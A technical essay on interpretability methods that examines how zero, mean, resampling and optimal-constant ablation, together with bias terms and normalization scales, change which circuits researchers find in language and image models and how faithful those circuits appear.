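Both answers are right, since they answer different questions. Zero ablation shows what the model needs to do the task from scratch, while resampling shows what it needs to distinguish inputs, given everything they have in common. Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until someone specifies the ablation. For the indirect-object task, they recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that decides a name comes next, and mean ablation if it should take that mechanism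 as given. The advice on mean ablation assumes a mean over task prompts, since a mean over ordinary text would also remove most of that mechanism.

The difference between zero ablation and resampling had already distorted a benchmark. Earlier researchers had tested three discovery methods on X-Proportion and on a second compiled program that reverses a sequence. The methods used resampling or an approximation to it, but the researchers compared the results with the circuits that zero ablation requires, and none of the methods recovered those circuits perfectly. Miller and colleagues compared the results with the circuits that resampling requires, and changed two of the methods to ablate edges instead of nodes. All three methods then recovered the correct circuits perfectly. The compiled models are tiny and lack the redundancy of trained ones, so the perfect scores are little evidence of how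 the methods perform elsewhere. But they do show that a method can score poorly because its results are compared with a circuit defined by a different kind of ablation.

### The constant that does the least damage

Li and Janson start by asking how well the model could have done without a given component. They say replacing an activation can hurt performance through deletion, when later layers lose information they need, or through spoofing, when the replacement supplies misleading information. Spoofing may make the model treat the prompt as a different one, as the wrong sport does in the sports experiment, or it may contradict what other components supply and produce a combination that never occurred in training.

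To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they propose optimal ablation, which replaces the component's output with the constant that keeps the ablated model closest to the original. For a component A and a loss L,

a* = the value of a that minimizes E[ L(M_A(X, a), M(X)) ]

where M(X) is the intact model's output on a random prompt X from the task, and M_A(X, a) is the output with the component fixed at a. There is no formula for a*. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

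Among all replacements that are independent of the prompt, the optimal constant a* gives the smallest rise in loss. Let g(a) be the expected loss with the component fixed at a, so that a* minimizes g. Zero ablation gives g(0), mean ablation gives g(μ), and resampling from random prompts gives an average of g over the values the component usually takes. None of these can be lower than g(a*). Like the other replacements, a* carries no information about the prompt, so any additional loss they cause must come from spoofing.

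Li and Janson measured this for the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, ablating one component at a time. They also compared each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which they regard as the best of the older methods when researchers can construct suitable corrupted prompts.

| Replacement | Loss increase under optimal ablation, as a share of the increase under this method (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
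|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean over task prompts | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled from a random task prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over prompts with other names | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual prompt | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

The choice of constant, rather than missing information, accounts for about two thirds of the median component's apparent importance under mean ablation and nearly nine tenths under zero ablation.

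The same pattern holds for circuits. With optimal constants replacing everything outside the circuit, the best 1,000-edge circuits had 32% lower loss than with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resampling. Li and Janson also compared automatically found circuits with those earlier researchers had worked out by hand. Under the older ablation methods, automatic search found smaller circuits with 84% to 85% lower loss than the hand-made circuit for identifying indirect objects, and 70% to 84% lower loss on a second task, completing a year range with a later year. Under optimal ablation, the best circuits of the same size as the hand-made ones had only 29% and 42% lower loss on the two tasks.

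They read this as support for their method, since the hand-made circuits rest on a detailed understanding of the model and arguably contain the important parts. The argument depends on that assumption, which the retests by Miller and colleagues give some reason to doubt for the indirect-object circuit.

Another concern is that optimal ablation fits its constants to the task. In the example at the start of this section, gradient descent could choose 7 instead of 5 if a stronger push towards names lowered the loss. A constant cannot indicate which name is right on a particular prompt, but it can give the model information about the task, or move later neurons into a range where they work better. A low loss therefore shows that the circuit could do the task with favourable constants around it, but not that the intact model relies on the circuit to the same extent. Li and Janson also phrase their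 question in terms of what the model could have achieved.

The method also limits the choice of search algorithm. The best constants depend on which edges are in the circuit, so a search that tests edges one by one would have to refit the constants at every step. Li and Janson instead used searches that adjust masks by gradient descent, which can fit the constants at the same time.

### Whether the mean is a stand-in for resampling

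One view is that mean ablation is only an approximation to resampling. Let f(x, y) be the model's score when the circuit runs on prompt x and the ablated components hold the values y. Mean ablation computes f(x, E[y]), the score at the average value. On this view, researchers really want E[f(x, y)], the average score over all the values that the ablated components might take. Estimating that well takes many runs per prompt. With only one run, a single resampled value gives a noisy estimate, and mean ablation gives a different approximation.

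If f were linear in y, the two quantities would be equal. Transformers are not linear, so the quantities can differ a lot. Suppose an ablated head writes +1 and −1 equally often, and a later neuron squares what it reads. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with 0, so the neuron outputs 0, which it never does in the intact model. With any resampled value, the neuron outputs 1 as usual.

Resampling has its own bias, because each resampled value pushes the model towards the answer to some other prompt. Averaging over many draws removes this bias only if the draws push it towards the different answers equally often, and in the sports experiment they never pushed it towards the right one. Mean ablation doesn't push the model towards a particular answer, but it may put the model in a state that no real prompt produces.

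The most systematic case for resampling comes from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a method for testing explanations of what a network does. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, treats an explanation as a claim about which activations one could swap for others without changing the model's behaviour. The test carries out those swaps and checks. Gao and colleagues summarize its demands as two conditions:

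1. If an explanation gives two values of a node the same meaning, they must be interchangeable. Suppose it claims that a neuron exceeds some threshold exactly when a variable holds a string. Replacing one value above the threshold with any other that occurs in practice should then make no difference.
2. If an explanation calls a node irrelevant, any value that the node takes during pretraining must be an acceptable replacement.

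The second condition covers the whole range of values, but mean ablation shows only that one of them is acceptable.

The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives three objections to using zero or mean ablation for this purpose. Both take the model away from its normal activations in an unprincipled way, have effects on measured performance that are hard to predict, and remove variation that the model might depend on.

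Gao and colleagues defend their use of the mean against each objection. They argue that unusual activations matter only if the circuit depends on nodes classed as irrelevant in the explanation, and that even then such activations should usually hurt performance. Unpredictable effects should also make circuits look worse on average, so they are unlikely to make the method look better than it is. Ablating the circuit itself destroyed performance, which reduces the concern about lost variation but does not remove it.

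The first two answers rely on the typical case, which is reasonable for a circuit chosen in advance. This is less reassuring when a search compares many circuits and keeps the smallest one with low loss, because the search will tend to pick the exceptions where an unusual state helps.

Gao and colleagues also argue that mean ablation finds more complete circuits than swapping activations between paired prompts. In one of their tasks, the model must decide whether to follow a variable name with ".add" or "+=", depending on whether the variable began as a set or a string. Paired prompts use the same variable name and differ only in the starting value. The model copies the variable name to the place where the code sets that value, so that it can find the value later. Swapping activations within a pair leaves the name unchanged, so this copying step never appears in the circuit. Mean ablation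 disrupts the step, so the circuit has to include it. In early experiments, the team got good scores much more easily with paired swaps, but found the circuits unsatisfying.

They also report that causal scrubbing's second condition was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. This result differs from the previous finding because the replacement activations come from different kinds of prompts. Resampling from a paired prompt removes very little because that prompt is nearly identical to the original, while a random draw from the pretraining data shares almost nothing with the original and also brings in unrelated information. Resampling can therefore be an easier or a harder test than mean ablation, depending on the reference prompts.

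Gao and colleagues accept that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing. The circuits meet the first condition on some tasks but not all, and the team expects that full confidence will require some version of causal scrubbing. However, causal scrubbing can pass a wrong explanation, because the average loss may stay the same if the swaps make the model better on some inputs and worse on others.

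### Whether zero or mean gives smaller circuits

The reasoning from X-Proportion suggests that zero ablation should give larger circuits than mean ablation over task prompts, because the circuit must also supply the information that is the same in every prompt. This argument applies less directly to the replication in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, which used a mean over pretraining data, as Gao and colleagues did. Still, the difference is surprisingly large. At a given loss, zero ablation gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation in all but one of the plotted comparisons.

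The author switched to zero ablation for the rest of the project. The simple task of matching a pronoun to a name took about 10 nodes with zero ablation and around 100 with mean ablation. In hindsight, the author writes that the larger circuits might have been more faithful. A commenter under the post was surprised by the finding, because their own experiments had generally shown the opposite.

Both reports may be accurate. The replication used two-layer models trained on simple stories, and it is unclear which models or tasks the commenter had in mind. Zero is also less arbitrary in weight-sparse models than in most others. Training forces about three quarters of the activations at many points in these models to be exactly zero, so zero is the most common value there, and a node may rarely take its mean value. Results on these models are therefore weak evidence about zero ablation in ordinary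 transformers. At the least, the conflict means that circuit sizes cannot be compared between papers that use different replacement values, even if the graphs and target losses match.

### How often the choice changes the conclusion

Some recent results suggest that the replacement value matters less when researchers ablate a small part of a model. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks in five language models with about 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. They ranked each model's components by estimated importance on each of 1,000 prompts per task, and defined the task's circuit as the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts. They then ablated each circuit, first with zeros and then with means over the corrupted prompts, and measured the loss of accuracy on its own task and on the other five.

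Across all 180 combinations of model, circuit and task, the accuracy losses under the two ablation methods correlated at 0.97 for circuits of attention heads and MLP layers. For circuits of single neurons, the correlation was 0.80 or 0.86, depending on how importance was estimated. The main conclusions also held under both methods. Ablating a task's own circuit of heads and MLP layers reduced accuracy about as much as ablating another task's circuit, whereas circuits of neurons were much more task-specific.

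Some individual results still changed considerably with the replacement value. In the base version of Llama 3.2 3B, with one of the two ways of estimating importance, ablating a task's own neurons reduced accuracy by 19.9 percentage points more than ablating those of other tasks when the replacement was zero, and by 32.2 points more when it was the mean. A high correlation is compatible with such differences because the accuracy losses ranged from almost none to nearly total.

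The experiment also differs from a faithfulness test in two ways that probably favour agreement. Li and Subramani ablated only the circuit, which is a small part of the ablation set, whereas a faithfulness test ablates almost all of the set and so gives the constants many more chances to add up. They also used the same circuits for both methods, so the result does not show that searches with zero and mean ablation would have found the same ones.

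Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, did repeat the search, although they compared different kinds of resampling and not zeros with means. They studied ESM-3, a language model for proteins that treats each amino acid as a token. A protein often contains the same segment twice, and when the researchers hide one amino acid in one copy, the model can look it up in the other. To obtain replacement values, they corrupted the second copy in four ways:

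- replacing every amino acid with its most similar alternative
- replacing half of them with their least similar alternatives
- shuffling their order
- hiding all of them

All four kinds of corruption reduced the model's accuracy by similar amounts, but the circuits needed to reach 85% faithfulness differed in size. Replacing every amino acid with a similar one gave the smallest circuit. The smaller circuits lay largely inside the larger ones, which is modest evidence of a shared mechanism, since a small circuit overlaps more easily with a large one. Stronger evidence is that circuits found with one kind of corruption kept most of their faithfulness when tested with another. At the level of neurons, a search with shuffled segments recovered 83% of the neurons found by substituting similar amino acids. Pomerants and colleagues conclude that the choice of corruption affects a circuit's size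 more than the mechanism it reveals.

All four corruptions, however, leave the rest of the protein intact and target the same information, so they are similar. Zero and mean ablation can differ more, as they did in a small experiment posted on a forum. The author trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and found a feature that responds when a word or phrase repeats. To find out which attention head in the layer drives the feature, the author ablated the heads one at a time. Under zero ablation, head 3 stood out, with a 57% reduction in the feature. Under mean ablation, removing head 3 raised the feature by 7%, and the largest change was a 14% increase from removing head 2, which had almost no effect under zero ablation. For another feature, ablating head 6 caused a drop of about 30% with either method.

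The author attributes the disagreement to zero ablation disturbing the model, since no head outputs exactly zero during training. But head 3 could still be driving the feature. The means came from the same test sequences, all of which contained a repetition. If head 3 writes roughly the same signal whenever something repeats, the mean would contain that signal and mean ablation would leave it in place. Averaging over text without repetitions would help distinguish the two explanations. The experiment covers one layer of one model, and its effect sizes come from a single run.

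## Bias terms and other constants that stay in place

Mean ablation replaces the output of each removed component with its average, so a circuit depends on those averages as well as on the model's learned biases. Both are constants, and circuit sizes usually include neither.

### How averages join the bias

Take a neuron that computes f(W · a + b), where a is the vector of its inputs, W its weights, b its bias and f its activation function. If a researcher replaces the inputs outside the circuit with their averages, μ_removed, the neuron computes

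f(W_kept · a_kept + b′), with b′ = b + W_removed · μ_removed

Nothing in b′ depends on the prompt, so it is an ordinary bias with a new value.

Suppose the bias is −1 and the neuron has 50 inputs outside the circuit, each with an average of 0.1 and a weight of 0.4. Under mean ablation, these inputs add a constant 50 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 2, which moves the effective bias from −1 to +1. If the activation function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, the neuron outputs 1 even when all its remaining inputs are 0. With zero ablation, the bias would stay at −1, and the neuron would output 0 until the circuit's inputs added more than 1.

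Whether this resembles the intact model depends on how the removed inputs vary. If each stays close to 0.1 on every prompt, the neuron was already on by default in the intact model. But suppose all 50 are 0 on nine prompts out of ten and 1 on the tenth. Their averages are still 0.1, so the ablated neuron still outputs 1 by default. In the intact model, when the other inputs are 0, the neuron outputs 0 on the nine prompts and 19 on the tenth.

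Engineers use the same algebra to make networks smaller. Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache (2025), in *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks*, removed half of the MLP neurons from DeiT-Base, an image classifier, choosing those whose activations varied least. Accuracy fell from 81.7% to 66.4% when they added the neurons' average activations to the bias of the next layer, and to 26.0% when they left the averages out. About 40 percentage points of accuracy depended on constants that are the same for every image. Ten epochs of retraining brought the two versions to 81.0% and 80.6%, so the other weights can learn to make up for missing constants, but circuit experiments don't retrain them.

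*Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2023) describes the same correction for language models. In *CORP* (2026), another pruning paper, part of the benefit of compensating for removed units is ‖W_removed · μ_removed‖², the squared length of the bias shift. For the neuron above, this is 2² = 4.

### What a constant can and cannot do

A constant can set a neuron's threshold. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + b), where each input is 0 or 1. It is on only when both inputs are 1 if b = −1.5, but when at least one input is 1 if b = −0.5. A shift of +1 from removed components therefore turns an "and" into an "or", even though both weights stay the same.

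A constant can also favour one answer by raising its logit on every prompt. If the constant favours "she", a model with no other information will always rank "she" above "he". Its accuracy will be 50% if the two answers are equally common, but 90% if nine answers in ten are "she". High accuracy on an unbalanced set of prompts can therefore come from a constant rather than from an ability to do the task.

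Constants can also keep later layers in their usual range. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a handful of numbers in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the typical one and barely change from text to text. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, against a median size of about 0.2. It occurs at the first token, and similar values appear at the first full stop or line break.

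Sun and colleagues set these activations to zero in the layer where they first appear, which changed at most four of the about 40,000 activations there for a short sentence. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 5.47 to infinity, and its average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 69.0% to 36.8%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm. When they instead set the massive activations to their average values, perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy was 68.9%.

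A circuit search with zero ablation would have to include the components that produce these values, while a search with mean ablation could leave them out and still keep the values, provided the averages are specific to the token position. A value of 2,557 at a single position adds only 0.6 to the average over a text of 4,096 tokens, so averaging over all positions would remove most of it.

If only constants reach the output, the model gives the same probabilities on every prompt. Constants therefore affect how well the model distinguishes prompts only by changing how other components respond to inputs that vary.

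### How much biases can carry when weights are fixed

That indirect influence can be very large. Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, studied networks with one hidden layer whose weights are random and never change. They proved that training the biases alone is enough to approximate any continuous function on a bounded, closed set of inputs as closely as one likes, with high probability, if the layer is wide enough. The proof has two steps:

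1. A very wide random layer will almost certainly contain, by chance, a small group of neurons whose weights and biases are close to those of a network that computes the desired function.
2. Very negative biases switch off all the other neurons.

In this proof, the biases act as a mask, like those in a pruning search. The proof requires enormous widths, and Williams and colleagues present it as showing that a solution exists, not how large the network needs to be. Their experiments needed far fewer neurons. With 32,000 hidden neurons and one set of random weights, they trained separate biases for seven image classification tasks, such as recognizing digits or clothing. On most tasks, the networks did about as well as fully trained ones of the same size, which had around 25 million trainable parameters. In a direct comparison on handwritten digits, learned biases reached 93.4% accuracy and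 learned masks 91.9%.

Biases can also adapt a model that already has useful weights. In *BitFit*, Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2021) trained only the biases of BERT-base, an early language model, plus a small classifier for each task. The biases are 0.09% of the model's parameters. The average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, was 82.4, compared with 82.3 when they trained everything and 62.1 when they trained only the classifier. Training an equally small random selection of parameters gave 78.5, so much of the gain doesn't depend on the parameters being biases. With larger training sets, training the whole model worked better.

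*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) trained only one vector per layer, which was added to the residual stream after that layer. This raised the accuracy of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 1.1% to 70.4%, compared with 76.5% from training all the weights. Answers count only if the model puts them in a box, so part of the gain probably comes from learning the format. The vectors are the same for every problem, so they cannot contain the answers. The frozen weights must do the arithmetic, and the vectors get the model to use this ability.

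These experiments show what biases can do after being trained for a task. The biases in a circuit experiment come from the model's original training, on general text and with every component running, so they have not adapted to the task or to the ablation. The frozen BERT-base, which scored 62.1, is therefore a closer comparison than the version with retrained biases.

The averages that mean ablation leaves behind are an intermediate case. They are not trained, but a pruning search chooses which components to remove, and each removal shifts the biases of the neurons that take input from that component. With thousands of components to choose from, the search can adjust biases in many ways. The constants in optimal ablation are learned directly, as is the shift that Gao and colleagues fitted to the final logits.

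### Two misleading comparisons from image networks

Some studies appear to show that image classifiers rely mostly on their biases. A review, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), reports that a model using only its "bias term" still correctly classified more than 30% of CIFAR-100 test images. CIFAR-100 has 100 equally common classes, so a constant output would be correct for only 1% of images, which means this "bias term" must vary with the input.

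The bias term in that result varies with the input. For an input x, a ReLU network computes W(x) · x + b(x), where both W(x) and b(x) depend on which neurons are on. For example, ReLU(x − 1) equals x − 1 if x is above 1 and 0 otherwise. Its offset is −1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so the offset carries information about x. The offset also varies with the input in *Instance-wise Linearization of Neural Network for Model Interpretation* (2023), where it dominated the predictions of most of the networks tested. The size of its effect depends on the architecture. In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023), the offset accounted for most of the gap between competing classes in some models, but did not seem decisive in a model with LayerNorm.

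Comparing a network trained without biases to one whose biases were removed after training can also mislead, because a network that could have learned to do without biases may still depend on them if it was trained with them. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) trained three well-known image classifiers without biases, and accuracy fell only marginally. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) set the biases of trained networks to zero. Some networks were sensitive to this, and all of those used batch normalization, which rescales activations using statistics from the training data.

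### Constants in pruned circuits

The replication in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* includes a circuit in which some nodes supply only constants. The circuit is for a task where the model has to continue a phrase like "when leo ran to the beach" with "he" or "she". Two value channels in an attention head carry the information about the name. The circuit also contains outputs of the second MLP layer that receive no input from any other node in the circuit, so they write the same values on every prompt.

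These constants may make both pronouns more likely at once. The loss for this task covers the whole vocabulary, so the circuit has to make the right pronoun more likely than every other word, not just the other pronoun. A constant can help by favoring both pronouns over other words, which is needed whatever the name is. One could test this by repeating the search with a loss that compares only "he" and "she", which should make the constant nodes unnecessary.

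The constant nodes add to the circuit's size, but the same constants would not if they came from the bias of a node already in the circuit or from the average of an ablated node. A node count therefore depends partly on where the model stores its constants.

The post's author also suspects that constants explain some of what the circuits leave out. The author ranked the model's nodes by how much ablating each one raised the task loss, then counted how many of the top 20 or so were in the circuit. Every circuit examined scored poorly, but many of the missing nodes were active on most tokens and hard to interpret. The author suspects that these nodes mainly keep activations in their normal range, "similar to a constant bias term", and so doubts that the score measures faithfulness well.

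This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the author saw such nodes with mean ablation as well as zero ablation. If a node's output really were constant, replacing it with its average would change nothing, and the node would not rank as important. Perhaps the nodes are constant on the task prompts but have a different average over general text. Replacing them with their average over the task prompts would test this. If the loss still rose, the nodes would be carrying information that differs between prompts, and their absence from the circuit would count against it.

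Gao and colleagues ran a similar test on the seemingly constant query that their string-closing circuit uses to find the opening quotation mark. Fixing it at a constant value across their whole pretraining dataset raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token. Setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147, more than five times as much. A constant therefore preserves most of the query's effect on the loss, even outside the string-closing task.

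The query also shows why a constant can be essential to a mechanism. An attention score is the product of a query and a key. If the query is 0, the scores are 0 at every position and the head can't single out the quotation mark. Any fixed positive query solves this, and all the information about the text comes from the keys and values.

### The biases left out of the copy-suppression study

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) instead leaves biases out of its analysis of a single attention head in GPT-2 small, head 7 in layer 10. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because it has already appeared. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

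To test this account, they used the weights to calculate which token the head would attend to most for each token that earlier layers might predict. In 95.7% of cases, it was the predicted token itself. They left out the query and key biases to keep the formula simple. When they put the biases back, the results looked the same except for a tiny difference in how many tokens ranked first or second.

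Part of this result follows from the mathematics of attention. With biases b_Q and b_K, the score for attending to position j is

(q + b_Q) · (k_j + b_K) = q · k_j + b_Q · k_j + (q + b_Q) · b_K

The last term is the same for every position, and adding the same amount to every input of a softmax doesn't change its output. The key bias therefore has no effect on attention, as Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023) prove in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*. Consistent with this, Ben-Zaken and colleagues found that key biases did not change during training, while query biases were among those that changed most.

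The query bias is different because b_Q · k_j depends on the token at position j. It can make a head favour certain tokens whatever the current query is. It hardly mattered in McDougall and colleagues' check, but that check covered one head and one measurement, so it does not show that circuits can generally do without query biases.

Namazifar and colleagues argue that the value bias has a larger role than the query bias. Attention weights sum to 1, so a value bias contributes the same vector wherever the head attends. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) points out that a multi-head layer doesn't need separate value biases, because their contribution can be added to the layer's output bias without changing what the model computes.

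This rewriting does change the result of zero ablation. Setting the head's output to zero removes the constant if it belongs to the head, but not if it belongs to the layer's output bias. Zeroing the same head in two equivalent versions of a model can therefore give different scores. Mean ablation gives the same score in both versions.

### When leaving biases on is harmless

Leaving trained biases on does little harm when a paper claims only that certain components distinguish one prompt from another. The constants matter more when a paper reports an absolute circuit size or claims that the circuit contains everything needed for the task. The averages that replace removed components need more care than trained biases, because their combined shift can be large and depends on the circuit chosen.

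The simplest check is to calculate b′ for every neuron in the circuit and compare it with b. If the shift switches a neuron from off to on, as in the first example, the researcher can record how often that neuron is on in the intact model on the same prompts. If it is usually on, the shift has preserved its normal state, but if it is usually off, the circuit is using the neuron in a way that the model does not.

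One can test whether a node acts as a useful constant by running the otherwise intact model twice, first with the node fixed at its average over the task prompts and then with it set to zero. If it is a useful constant, fixing it at its average does little damage and setting it to zero does much more, as in the experiments by Sun and colleagues and Gao and colleagues. If both do serious damage, the node's variation matters and the circuit has to explain it.

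Trained biases can also be included in the ablation set. A researcher would set them to zero in the circuit and, for comparison, in the full model. If both fail, the test provides little information about the circuit, because the full model cannot do the task without its biases either. If only the circuit fails, it depends on the biases more than the full model does. Biases on the attention keys have no effect, so they can be left out of this test.

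Running the empty circuit shows whether the always-on part contains anything besides constants. Under mean ablation with the same averages for every prompt, constants alone produce identical logits on all prompts. If the logits differ, some part outside the ablation set still depends on the input.

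## Normalization layers that rescale the pruned model

Unlike a trained bias, which adds a fixed amount, a normalization layer divides the residual stream by a number that depends on the stream itself. Ablating some components therefore rescales the contributions of the others. Most circuit experiments always leave this division on, and it can make a few components look far more capable than they are in the intact model.

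### How removing components amplifies the rest

For a vector x with H entries, LayerNorm computes

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / σ + β

where μ is the mean of the entries, σ = √(ε + the mean of (x_h − μ)²) is the normalization scale, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. RMSNorm has the same form without subtracting μ. The division is the only part that researchers cannot fold into neighbouring weights, because σ differs from token to token.

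Multiplying x by any positive number scales σ by the same factor, so the layer's output does not change, apart from the effect of the tiny ε. The output therefore depends on the direction of the stream vector but not on its length. If an ablation shrank everything in the stream to a tenth of its size, the next block would receive the same input as before.

Suppose ten nodes each write 1 unit towards the right answer, alongside unrelated activity of length 100 at right angles to it. The stream vector has length √(10² + 100²) = 100.5, so after normalization the signal is 10/100.5 = 0.10. (Dividing by the length instead of σ changes all such figures by the same factor.) A pruning search keeps two of the ten nodes and removes most of the unrelated activity, cutting its length to 5. The signal becomes 2/√(2² + 5²) = 2/5.39 = 0.37. The circuit writes a fifth as much towards the answer as the full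 model, yet its normalized signal is almost four times as strong. If the researcher kept dividing by the original 100.5, the signal would be 0.02.

Recomputing the scale can greatly change circuit size. Suppose the logit difference is 30 times the normalized signal and the target loss is 0.15, which requires a logit difference of about 1.8. With the scale recomputed, a single node beside unrelated activity of length 5 gives 30 × 1/5.10 = 5.9, which is more than enough. With the original scale, six nodes give 1.79, just short of the target, so the circuit needs seven.

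The effect of the amplification depends on where it happens. Apart from constants, a smaller scale at the last normalization multiplies every logit by the same factor, which raises the probability of the top token but doesn't change how the tokens rank. The last scale therefore affects the loss and the logit difference but hardly affects accuracy. A researcher who keeps the original scale can produce the same amplification by multiplying the logits, in the example by 100.5/5.39 = 18.7. Gao and colleagues fitted a multiplier of this kind to their pruned models, so keeping the original scale at the last normalization would have had little effect on the final loss in their setup.

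Earlier normalization steps feed attention and MLP blocks, which are nonlinear, so amplification there can change the answer itself. In the example, the normalized signal is 0.10 in the full model and 0.37 in the pruned model, so a neuron that switches on above 0.2 would be on only in the pruned model.

The replacement values also affect how much the stream shrinks. Zero ablation tends to shrink it most. Resampling replaces an output with another of similar length, but it still tends to shrink the stream because components often write in similar directions. Suppose the rest of the stream has length 10 and a head adds 1 in the same direction, so the total is 11. If the head's output on an unrelated prompt also has length 1 but is at right angles to the rest of the stream, resampling reduces the total to √(10² + 1²) ≈ 10.05.

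Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for one attention head in Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They examined the 2% of tokens where the head's direct contribution to the right answer was largest. Replacing the head's output with zeros lowered the final normalization scale on all of these tokens. Replacing it with its mean lowered the scale on 98.75% of them, and using resampled values lowered it on 90.66%. The change was small for a single head, but a circuit experiment ablates most of the ablation set at once.

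### Pruning with frozen scales

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* tests whether pruning exploits this by freezing the normalization scales. For each batch of prompts, the experiment runs the original model, stores all its normalization scales and uses them in the pruned model's run. The resulting circuits were much larger. The example above would predict this, since the residual stream after the last layer was smaller in the pruned model than in the original.

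The experiment froze every scale in the model, so it does not show how much of the growth comes from the last scale. Freezing can also make a block's input unusually short. In an intact model, the division gives every block an input of about the same length. With the frozen scale in the example, the next block would receive a vector about 5% of the usual length (5.39/100.5). The block's biases would not shrink, so they could dominate the result. Some of the extra nodes may therefore mainly restore the stream to a length that later blocks can use.

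The author also checked whether freezing the scales produces circuits that generalize more like the original model. The searches used prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the two names always had opposite genders. The author then tested the circuits on prompts in which both names had the same gender. In the larger of two models, circuits found with frozen scales did better on the new prompts than circuits from ordinary pruning, but in the smaller model they did worse, which surprised the author.

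Each comparison covers 100 pruning runs with different random seeds, but the runs are not independent. The author tuned the search hyperparameters once for each model and task and used the best setting in all 100 runs. A lucky or unlucky setting would affect all of them, so the opposite results may be due more to the settings than to freezing. The author still considers it "morally correct" to freeze the scales, since this prevents the amplification, but concludes that it does not fully solve the problem of unfaithful circuits.

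These searches used zero ablation, so the effect may be smaller for the circuits of Gao and colleagues, who used mean ablation.

Freezing can also fail outright. When Zhang froze the scales while searching for circuits in vision transformers, the averages that replaced ablated nodes sometimes gave a token far more variance than it had in the original run. Dividing by the original scale then produced values so large that the computation overflowed. As a result, nine class circuits collapsed to zero nodes, including four of the 20 for the dense model. Zhang was also looking for a core of nodes shared by all the circuits. A single empty circuit makes that core empty, so the collapses alone emptied it in two of the models.

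Zhang's solution was a clamp that divides by the original scale or the current one, whichever is larger. This prevents normalization from amplifying a weakened stream but still lets it shrink an inflated one. In the two-node example, the clamp would divide by 100.5 and give the same 0.02 as freezing. If the replacement values instead made the stream four times as long as in the original run, the clamp would divide by the longer length and keep the values from growing too large.

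### Self-repair

Researchers had met a related problem when ablating single components, called self-repair, in which later parts of a model tend to compensate for the ablation. Wang and colleagues found it in the indirect-object circuit. When they ablated the name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, other heads did part of this copying instead. The model therefore did better than the importance of the ablated heads would suggest.

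Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair on ordinary text. They started from a head's direct effect, which is how much its own output raises the logit of the right next token, leaving out anything that later components do with that output. They then ablated the head and defined

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the right token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

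Rushing and Nanda ablated each attention head of Pythia-1B separately, with resampled values, over a million tokens of the model's training data. Self-repair partly offset the loss of many heads in later layers, including some in the last layer. In Pythia models, a layer's attention heads and MLP run in parallel, so only the final normalization and the output matrix come after the last layer's heads. Rushing and Nanda had expected nearly all self-repair to come from attention heads and MLP layers, but in the last layer only the normalization scale could be responsible.

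The arithmetic is short. Let r be the final stream vector, L the direction in which the output matrix reads the right token, and S the original scale, so that the logit is (r · L)/S. Ablating a head changes r by Δh and the scale to S′, and the new logit is ((r + Δh) · L)/S′. Subtracting the old logit from the new one gives

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

The first term is the amplification of everything already in the stream. It can be large because it multiplies the whole logit, whereas the second term involves only one head's contribution to it.

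The same formula applies to the difference between two logits. Suppose the right token leads a wrong one by 10 and the ablated head contributed 1 to that lead. If the scale stayed the same, the lead would fall by 1. With S/S′ = 1.02, it changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 1 = −0.82, so a 2% change in scale reduces the head's measured effect by 18%. With S/S′ = 1.11, the change is −0.01 and the head looks irrelevant. Larger ratios make the lead grow. Rushing and Nanda observed something similar in Pythia-160M, where zero-ablating a last-layer head with a positive direct effect could raise the right token's logit.

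The final normalization scale may make up for about 30% of an ablated head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda got this figure by dividing the compensation into parts due to later heads, later MLP layers and the scale, using the 2% of tokens on which each head had the largest direct effect, and averaging across many layers. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a head has a direct effect of 1 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.4, the self-repair is 0.6. If the scale contributes 0.3 of that, it has offset 30% of the direct effect but supplied half of the self-repair.

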